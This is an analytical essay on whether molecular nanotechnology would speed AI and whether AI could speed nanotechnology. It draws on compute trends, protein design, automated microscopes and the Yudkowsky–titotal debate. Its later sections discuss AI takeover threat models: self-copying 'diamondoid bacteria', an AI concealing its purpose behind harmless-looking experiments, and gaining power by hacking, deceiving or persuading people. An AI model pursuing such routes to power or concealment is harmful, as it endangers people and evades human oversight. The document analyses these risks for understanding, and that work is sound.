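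Freitas and Merkle reported in 2004 that matching a human mind would take roughly 10 to 1,000 trillion operations a second. One H100 card reaches the top of that range when it uses 16-bit numbers. The estimate may be too low, and it covers only running a mind. Training one takes far more computation. Even so, this much computing power once seemed to require a revolution in manufacturing, and companies now buy H100s by the hundred thousand.

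### Which had better come first?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom cared more about the order than the dates. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he listed ways intelligent life from Earth could suddenly die out, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first. Badly programmed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) came fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation that somebody shuts down. Bostrom offered the ranking mainly to start a discussion.

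He put nanotechnology first because he thought a destructive self-copying robot would be much easier to develop than a defence against it. Governments would also find the technology hard to control, because it doesn't require rare isotopes or large factories that inspectors could spot.

Bostrom argued in other work that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. A safe superintelligence could help people control nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers, one after the other. He later added that cheap hardware lets developers build AI by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. On this view, a nanofactory that made computers for a few dollars a kilogram would be dangerous partly because it would bring AI sooner.

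The argument depends heavily on the superintelligence being safe. One with the wrong goals would make nanotechnology more dangerous, because it could develop the technology and use it. AI is now well ahead of nanotechnology, as Bostrom preferred, but companies pursued it for commercial reasons, and nobody arranged the order for safety.

### Money, scale and better methods

The computation used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built bigger machines, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth for the leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, or some 10,000-fold in total. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s.

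The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI also saw signs of a further slowdown, but these could be due to chance or a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers in quantity.

The computing used for training therefore grows twice as fast as the supply of chips, which can't last. A developer that trained its models on a tenth of the world's AI computing would need all of it in a little over three years. Longer training runs can delay this, but Epoch AI argues that the whole build-out would eventually have to speed up for training to keep growing at this rate.

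Better methods have also helped a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, so better methods and competition between sellers account for the remaining factor of roughly 3 to 7.

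AI developers have also gained computing power by spending more. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At an annual rate, that is about a ninetyfold increase. In about three years, investors gave one company most of the hundredfold gain that supporters of nanotechnology hoped to get from new machines.

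### Better chips or more of them?

Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, with a likely range of 36 to 66 per cent. Total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7 (2.5 ÷ 1.49). This split is approximate because the two growth rates cover slightly different periods.

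Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $3.8 billion spent on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after adjusting for inflation. Spending therefore rose about sixteenfold during the boom, while the chips became 2.5 times better value.

The split for training is similar. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a page from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 33 per cent to training for longer, and only 27 per cent to better chips.

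Some of the improvement in performance per dollar isn't technical, because computing can get cheaper through smaller profit margins as well as smaller transistors. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip gave about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google, because it uses what Google pays its manufacturers, while Nvidia's price includes a large profit.

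Fast memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor into one unit) limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so transistors were not the main bottleneck. Epoch AI also reports that an executive at the memory maker Micron called the mismatch between supply and demand the most significant in 25 years. A better switch would not have relieved that shortage, but a computer built atom by atom, with its memory beside its logic, might have.

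Electricity and money set looser limits, but AI is getting closer to them. AI chips' power draw per dollar of purchase price has stayed roughly flat, so if spending on them grows 1.7-fold a year, their demand for power grows at about the same rate. Starting from 30 gigawatts, that demand would reach about 430 gigawatts in five years, not far below the average electricity use of the United States. A gigawatt-scale data centre also takes about two years to build.

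Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If it kept growing 1.7-fold a year, it would equal the present output of the world economy in about nine years. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations within months. The companies can borrow for a time, but growth that comes from spending more has to slow well before the nine years are over.

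### How much is a hundredfold gain worth?

Suppose a nanofactory could make computers that give 100 times as much computing for the same money. If ordinary computing grows by a factor g each year, a gain of G is worth this many years of growth:

t = ln G / ln g

For a hundredfold gain and 2.5-fold annual growth, this is 4.6 ÷ 0.92, or about five years. A tenfold gain equals two and a half years of growth, and a ten-thousandfold gain only ten. The result depends a lot on the kind of growth used for comparison.

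| Comparison | Growth a year | Worth of a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | 5 years |
| Training compute of leading language models | 5-fold | about 3 years |
| Fall in price of a given test score | 5- to 10-fold | 2 to 3 years |
| Chip performance per dollar alone | 1.49-fold | about 12 years |
| Ordinary computing after a sharp slowdown | 1.2-fold | about 25 years |

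The last row is hypothetical, but it matters because nanofactories are unlikely to appear while the present boom lasts. By the time they do, spending will probably have levelled off and conventional chips may be close to their limits, so each gain in hardware would save more years than it would today.

Energy efficiency alone would help much less, because chips cost far more than their electricity. At recent prices, cutting electricity use a hundredfold would let an owner buy only about 17 per cent more computing with the same budget, equal to two months of growth at the current rate. Where power is the limit, efficient chips would help more because a site could run far more of them, but the owner would still have to buy them all. The five-year figure depends on nanofactories making computers cheap as well as efficient.

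### When would it have to arrive?

A working atom-built computer would not help AI immediately. Engineers would first have to design a processor for AI, manufacture it in quantity, connect it to power and cooling, and rewrite software for it. Even new number formats on otherwise familiar chips took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI. Five years from the first useful machine to widespread use seems a reasonable guess. Self-copying factories could speed up the manufacturing, but not the software work. The first machines might also be worse than ordinary chips, as the first nanotube processors were.

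Suppose very capable AI needs a fixed amount of computing and would arrive in year T without nanotechnology. If atom-built computers first work in year A and take D years to come into wide use, they bring AI forward by T − A − D years or ln G / ln g years, whichever is smaller. If T − A − D is negative, they save no time.

Forecasts of T vary widely, and Kurzweil's 2029 is among the earliest. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every task. For a similar question about fully automating every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The gap of nearly 70 years between the answers is a good reason not to take either date too seriously. AI has also advanced very quickly since the survey, so the later dates deserve less weight now.

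Forecasts of A are no better. Drexler and Phoenix hoped that development would take a decade, which gives an optimistic date of about 2035 for a programme starting now, while titotal's minimum of 60 years gives 2083. The table uses these dates with a five-year delay.

| AI arrives anyway in | Atom-built computers first work in | Gain | Growth of ordinary computing | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
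| 2029 | 2035 | any | any | none |
| 2047 | 2035 | 10-fold | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 2047 | 2035 | 100-fold | 2.5-fold | 5 years |
| 2047 | 2035 | 10,000-fold | 2.5-fold | 7 years |
| 2047 | 2035 | 100-fold | 1.2-fold | 7 years |
| 2047 | 2045 | any | any | none |
| 2116 | 2083 | 100-fold | 1.2-fold | 25 years |

In the 2047 cases where the computers first work in 2035, they come into wide use in 2040, so even a very large gain in performance could save at most seven years. A ten-year delay removes the benefit completely. The arrival date therefore matters more than whether the machines are a hundred or ten thousand times better, although designers have calculated the performance gain in the most detail.

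This calculation leaves out any help from AI systems in chip design or AI research. It also assumes that computing power is what limits AI progress. If developers need a new idea instead, a hundredfold gain in computing would let them try more experiments, but it might save far less than five years.

### Too late, or just in time?

People who think nanotechnology will come too late to speed up AI assume that developers can build very capable AI with computing that is already on sale or soon will be. Recent evidence supports them. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, looked at internal data from Anthropic and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following 12 months, as the website Globaia reported in November 2026. This judgement covered only one company, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times before reaching it. But a year is a long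 time at the present pace of AI development, and no nanofactory will exist by the end of it.

This view also assumes that progress in nanotechnology stays slow until AI becomes powerful. Powerful AI might well speed up that progress, but the AI would already exist by then.

On the opposite view, a shortage of chips need not stop AI from improving. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is probably near, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks and have to keep a lot of text in memory. Developers can cope by raising prices, moving everyday users to smaller models and making better use of the chips they have. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

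Nanotechnology would matter only if the shortage lasted for decades, despite all the improvements still available in ordinary chips and software, and if nanofactories began making computers cheaply in that time. This is possible, especially if investors lose patience and AI turns out to need several more hundredfold increases in computing. But it looks much less likely than the first view, because it requires both a long delay in AI and fairly early success in a field that has so far built structures of 18 carbon atoms.

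Even if a nanofactory arrived after the first very capable AI system, it could change how widely people use AI. If it made computing a hundred times cheaper, the system's owner could run a hundred times as many copies for the same money, and many more people could afford to run their own.

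## Could AI make molecular manufacturing arrive quickly?

AI could make molecular manufacturing arrive much sooner than it would at the present pace of research, but probably not within days or weeks. AI systems already design proteins, speed up chemistry calculations and move molecules with a microscope. They have helped much less with the slowest part of the work, finding out why an experiment failed and trying again. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would need very few experiments, while the computational physicist titotal thinks it would need a great many. The 2026 carbon-placing experiments support each of them on some points.

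### Designing proteins

AI has helped most with proteins. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into. In a 2020 contest to predict unpublished structures, its median error in the position of the chain's backbone was about 0.1 nm, less than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century.

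Protein design reverses this process, starting with a useful shape and finding a chain that will fold into it. In 2023 Joseph Watson, David Baker and colleagues described RFdiffusion, which works much like an AI image generator. They trained a neural network to restore scrambled versions of known protein structures a little at a time. The network can then turn a random arrangement into a plausible new structure. A second network selects the amino acids, and AlphaFold predicts whether the chain will fold as planned. In the laboratory, 19 per cent of the designs bound to their target proteins, roughly a hundred times the success rate of earlier methods. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported an average success rate of 46 per cent for another program, BindCraft, ranging from 10 to 100 per cent depending on the target.

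These rates are excellent for anyone who can test several designs. At 19 per cent, a batch of 20 has a better than 98 per cent chance of containing one that works. But if a machine needed five new, untested parts to work the first time, all five would do so only about once in 4,000 attempts at 19 per cent, and about once in 50 at 46 per cent. Gripping a target is also simpler than placing a building block and letting go of it.

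Drexler argues in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, that AI has unblocked progress towards advanced nanotechnology, largely by making molecules like these much easier to design. His argument is fair as far as design goes, though easier design helps the protein route he proposed in 1981 more than it helps work with microscopes. It also doesn't explain how soft machines made of protein would build stiff ones.

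### Predicting the forces between atoms

The amount of computing needed to calculate a chemical reaction rises steeply with the number of atoms. With density functional theory, the standard method, it rises roughly as the cube of that number, so a structure ten times larger takes about a thousand times as much computing. With the most trusted method for small molecules, it rises as the seventh power, so the same tenfold increase takes ten million times as much.

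A machine-learned model avoids most of this. Researchers run the slow calculation on many small structures, then train a neural network to predict the force on each atom from the positions of its neighbours. The computing time then grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million such calculations, on structures of up to 350 atoms, as training data. Such models can run about 10,000 times faster than the original method. At that rate, the 2006 study of placing dimers on diamond, which took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, would take about ten hours.

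This makes it possible to answer some old objections. In 2005 Richard Jones asked for a simulation of a fairly complex machine with both the mechanism and its mounting free to shake. In 2020 Weile Jia and colleagues used a machine-learned model to simulate 100 million atoms, 25 times as many as in Drexler's arm, and covered about a billionth of a second per day of computing. If a simulation of the arm ran 25 times faster, simulating one operation that lasts a millionth of a second would take about forty days, which is slow but feasible.

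AI can also run the calculations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes AI agents that together carry out a difficult kind of materials simulation from start to finish, so people without specialist training can use it.

None of this makes the underlying answers more accurate. A network trained on density functional theory reproduces that theory's errors, and even a small error in an energy barrier can change the predicted reaction rate many times over. The network may also do badly on arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data. A bond half broken by the pull of a tool could easily be such an arrangement.

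### Microscopes that run themselves

The most publicised AI-run microscope is at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in Tennessee. Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, describe how it arranges carbon monoxide molecules on copper at 9.7 degrees above absolute zero:

1. **Finding the molecules.** An image-recognition program, which the team trained on about 100 labelled images, locates every molecule in an STM scan.
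2. **Assigning targets.** Another program matches molecules to empty sites so that the total distance is short.
3. **Choosing the settings.** A neural network picks the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip.
4. **Sliding.** The tip comes down close to the molecule and drags it towards its site, if possible along a row of copper atoms, where sliding takes the least energy.
5. **Scoring.** A new scan shows where the molecule ended up. If it stopped a distance d from the target after starting at d₀, the move earns 10 × (1 − d/d₀) points. A molecule that arrives earns 100.

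The third step uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices to earn more points. Narasimha and colleagues first trained the network on recorded moves that used mostly random settings, then let it continue learning on the microscope. While building its first structure, the network settled on low voltages, high currents and slow movements. For that structure, the team counted a molecule as in place if it was within 0.3 nm of its target, so it could be one copper atom out of place.

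The larger structure, which has 37 molecules, took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a reprint of the laboratory's announcement. At 24 attempts and about 40 minutes per molecule, this is slower than the ten minutes per carbon dimer assumed earlier for a person at the controls, but an operator doesn't have to be present for most of the work. The announcement describes the system as working "without a human operator", but also calls the process semi-automated because a person still had to step in when the tip went bad. According to the paper, some molecules repeatedly moved the wrong way until an operator repaired the tip. The team also had to retrain the network when they fitted a new one.

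Automation doesn't always need AI, either. In 2016 Floris Kalff, Sander Otte and colleagues in the Netherlands used an automated STM to arrange gaps in a layer of chlorine atoms on copper into a memory of about 8,000 bits, a far larger structure than Oak Ridge's. Machine learning should be more useful where the right settings are hard to work out in advance or keep changing, as they do when the tip is unreliable.

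### Sliding molecules and making bonds

The Oak Ridge molecules sit on the copper without bonding to one another. They act as obstacles that steer the electrons at the metal's surface into a honeycomb pattern like graphene's. Narasimha and colleagues found the dip in the electrons' energy spectrum that graphene is known for, so the pattern worked as intended. The result is useful for physics, but the molecules don't form a solid object that could be lifted off the copper.

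The difference matters for learning by trial and error. A carbon monoxide molecule that stops in the wrong place can be moved again, so a program can make 24 attempts. A tool that forms a covalent bond in the wrong place is used up and may spoil the site. A program learning mechanosynthesis would therefore have to learn from far fewer failures, or have a large supply of tools and clean sites. Inverted-mode STM provides more of both than earlier methods.

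Researchers at the National University of Singapore have come closer to automated chemistry. *AI-enabled atomic robotic probe to advance quantum material manufacturing* describes a system that combines chemists' knowledge with AI to make magnetic pieces of graphene one molecule at a time. The system can change selected bonds within a molecule lying on a surface, but it reshapes a molecule that chemists have already supplied, whereas a molecular assembler would have to keep adding material to a growing structure.

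A similar program could probably improve the carbon experiments without any great advance in AI. When the company in Ottawa removed hydrogen from silicon, the tool sometimes took the wrong atom, perhaps because it was poorly aligned. Software is good at matching images and correcting for drift.

### Could a superintelligence skip the experiments?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence could probably get to advanced nanotechnology quickly. Their fullest recent statement is *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument goes roughly like this:

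1. Ribosomes and algae show that programmable, self-copying molecular factories are possible.
2. Evolution has left much better designs unexplored. It works through small changes that each have to be useful at once, and half a manipulator arm is no use. It also favours proteins with weak internal bonds, because small mutations can adjust them.
3. An engineer can plan many changes together, and could use proteins to build tools that work with stronger materials.
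4. Finding out how is mostly a problem of thinking, and the testing need not take long.

The first three steps are close to Drexler's 1981 argument and give good reasons to think something better than biology is possible. But they would be just as true if the work took a century. The claim about speed depends entirely on the fourth step, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call a guess.

Simpler designs might greatly reduce assembly time. *Nanosystems* roughly sketches an arm with millions of atoms, but a later atom-by-atom design for a similar kind of device needed only 2,596. Placing these atoms in pairs, at ten minutes a pair, would take nine days, compared with 38 years for Drexler's arm. The smaller device would still require a tool for every element in the design, and a success rate of about 99.95 per cent per step for an even chance of a perfect copy. It would also be difficult to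 make stiff enough. Even so, an AI that found much simpler designs might help the field more than a faster microscope would.

Titotal argued in 2023 that neither calculation nor intelligence can replace laboratory experiments. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a useful number of atoms, and good approximate simulations may take days or weeks each. An AI can learn the board game Go by playing an enormous number of games in a minute, but to learn surface chemistry it has to wait for people to order parts, prepare samples and repair equipment.

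The Nottingham group's trouble with diamond was titotal's main example. On silicon, an operator can repair a bad microscope tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the operator has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Titotal thought this was the kind of problem a theorist easily misses.

One reply from Yudkowsky's defenders was that predicting how proteins fold also looked hopeless in theory, because the general problem is extremely hard to compute, yet AlphaFold succeeded. This is a good reason not to treat a difficult equation as proof that a task is impossible. But AlphaFold had 170,000 solved structures to learn from, and no comparable dataset exists for mechanosynthesis. The carbon-building experiments on hydrogen-capped silicon consisted of only 351 operations.

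*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that an AI trying to hide its purpose could not learn most of what it needs from unrelated, harmless-looking experiments, because that knowledge is specific to nanomachines. The essay concludes that this obstacle could cause a long delay, but not that AI is safe.

Another reply is that a clever experimenter gets more from each experiment. *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also from the book's supplement, suggests combining many laboratory requests into one, or preparing for each of the ten most likely results. That would save time when the possible results are known, but it would help less when the result is one nobody anticipated.

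One participant in the discussion of titotal's essay imagined 10,000 of the best scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, who could think for a billion years but run almost no experiments. The participant gave them a 40 per cent chance of working out nanotechnology. That number is hard to interpret, but the thought experiment helps clarify the disagreement, because titotal's doubts are about missing information, and more time to think helps only if the information is already available.

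### What the carbon experiments change

The successful placement of carbon dimers weakens titotal's use of the diamond project as evidence. The project's obstacle came from one choice of material, and it was partly foreseeable, since Drexler had suggested in *Nanosystems* that silicon would be easier to build with than diamond. A good planner, human or artificial, might have avoided those ten months.

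The Ottawa team's flat silicon probe is also evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because a better idea removed most of the work of preparing a tip. An AI that had many such ideas could speed up experiments even if the instruments moved no faster.

Calculated bond energies correctly predicted whether a tool would keep its dimer when the energy gap between the competing bonds was wide, but not when it was tiny. So an AI would not need perfect simulations of every reaction. It could search for reactions with a wide gap and ignore the rest, and fast calculations that need little compute are very good for this. It is still unknown whether enough of those reactions exist to build a working machine.

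Titotal's broader point about surprises in the laboratory has held up well. The Ottawa team could not explain some of its failures, even with several of the field's best theorists involved.

### How much time could fast thinking save?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends a more orderly way to argue about such questions: choose a specific technology, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long it would need. For molecular manufacturing, a rough version is possible with figures from both sides. Take titotal's minimum of 60 years at the 2023 pace, and suppose that AI thinks 10,000 times faster than people, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If a share e of the 60 years goes on experiments, and AI makes that part k times faster, the total in years is:

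T = 60 × [(1 − e)/10,000 + e/k]

| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments at the old pace | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 10% | 6 years | 7 months | 3–4 weeks |
| 1% | 7 months | 3–4 weeks | 4 days |

Thinking never takes more than about two days, so making the AI think faster would barely shorten the times in the table. To finish in a week, the AI would have to cut the time spent on experiments to about five days, from 30 years in the top row or seven months in the bottom row.

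Nobody has measured e, but 1 per cent looks much too low. At Oak Ridge, a machine that chose its settings almost instantly still needed 25 hours to arrange 37 molecules. The speed-up k is harder to guess. An AI could avoid unnecessary experiments and run many at once, and a hundred microscopes might well do some of the work a hundred times faster. Extra microscopes would not help where each step depends on the previous result. The 60-year figure is also a guess.

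Robots are beginning to remove some of the delays that titotal described. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Run Robot Lab Creates Graphene and Builds Quantum Devices* (2026) reports that Qumus, a system at Princeton University, makes graphene and builds transistors from it without human help. It plans the experiment, carries it out, analyses the result and revises the plan. In China, Sun's *中国原子级制造* (2026) reports that a panel of experts expected AI and automation to speed up trial and error in atomic-scale manufacturing. Someone has to build such laboratories first, and a graphene robot would need a lot of new equipment to do mechanosynthesis.

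On these figures, it seems possible that a very capable AI could develop molecular manufacturing in a few years if it had many automated laboratories and people willing to supply them. Doing so in a few weeks would require nearly everything to work the first time.

### Does the case for AI catastrophe need nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky has often used nanotechnology to illustrate how a superintelligence might destroy humanity. In the best-known version, the AI designs protein machines that build a stronger second generation. These "diamondoid bacteria" copy themselves, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at about the same time. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase in 2021, and chemists don't use it. Yudkowsky presented the scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, meaning it would probably think of something better.

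If molecular manufacturing takes years of visible laboratory work, this scenario fails in its original form, because people would have time to notice. The wider argument does not depend on this scenario, because an AI much more capable than people might gain power without a nanofactory, by making money, breaking into computer systems, persuading or deceiving people, or using ordinary biotechnology.

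Yudkowsky and Soares take this view in their 2025 book. They left their long discussion of nanotechnology out of it, and *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* explains that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument". In the takeover story in the book's second part, they deliberately avoid giving the AI a general ability to manufacture with atomic precision. But they still think a superintelligence would probably develop some technology at least as powerful.

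Losing nanotechnology as an example does make a difference. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI had five independent routes to power, each with a 20 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one worked would be 67 per cent, compared with 59 per cent if there were only four. Nanotechnology may also matter more than the average route, because Yudkowsky chose it as a particularly clear case.

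This question matters most for claims about how quickly an AI could cause a catastrophe and how much warning people would have. An AI runs on chips, which depend on power stations, mines and extremely complicated factories that people operate. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its own hardware unless it had something to do those people's work. Self-copying nanomachines would solve that problem at once. Without them, the AI would need many capable robots, or would have to keep people working for it, perhaps for years. That could still end very badly, but it would give people more chances to see what was happening and stop it.

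### Nanotechnology after the robots

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts nanotechnology near the end of this process. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages of growth after AI can do all mental work:

1. **AI directs human workers.** People do the physical work with much better instructions. Output might grow tenfold within a few years.
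2. **Robots replace the workers.** Robot factories build more robot factories, and might at first double in number about once a year.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build copies of themselves, and might eventually double in days or weeks.

The last figure comes from manufacturing trends and comparisons with living things, not from a machine design. It is not absurd, since algae can double in less than a day, but algae are soft and make only what they need.

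This order of events avoids the weakest part of the quick scenario, because by the third stage AI would have had years of access to robots, laboratories and factories and would not have to guess how a surface behaves. If the amount of research doubled every year from the 2023 level, 60 years' worth would be complete in about five and a half years. That is the best case, since it assumes that all the work can be done in parallel. Under this order of events, AI would already have transformed the world before nanotechnology arrived, so nanotechnology would be a result of very rapid growth rather than its cause.

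Drexler expects a different kind of AI from the one in Yudkowsky's scenario. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many systems that each do a limited job, without needing a single agent with its own goals. Some systems would propose molecular designs, others would test them, and people would choose what to build. RFdiffusion and the Oak Ridge microscope fit this description well. Qumus fits it less well because a single system plans, performs and revises the whole experiment. Companies have strong reasons to want more systems like that.
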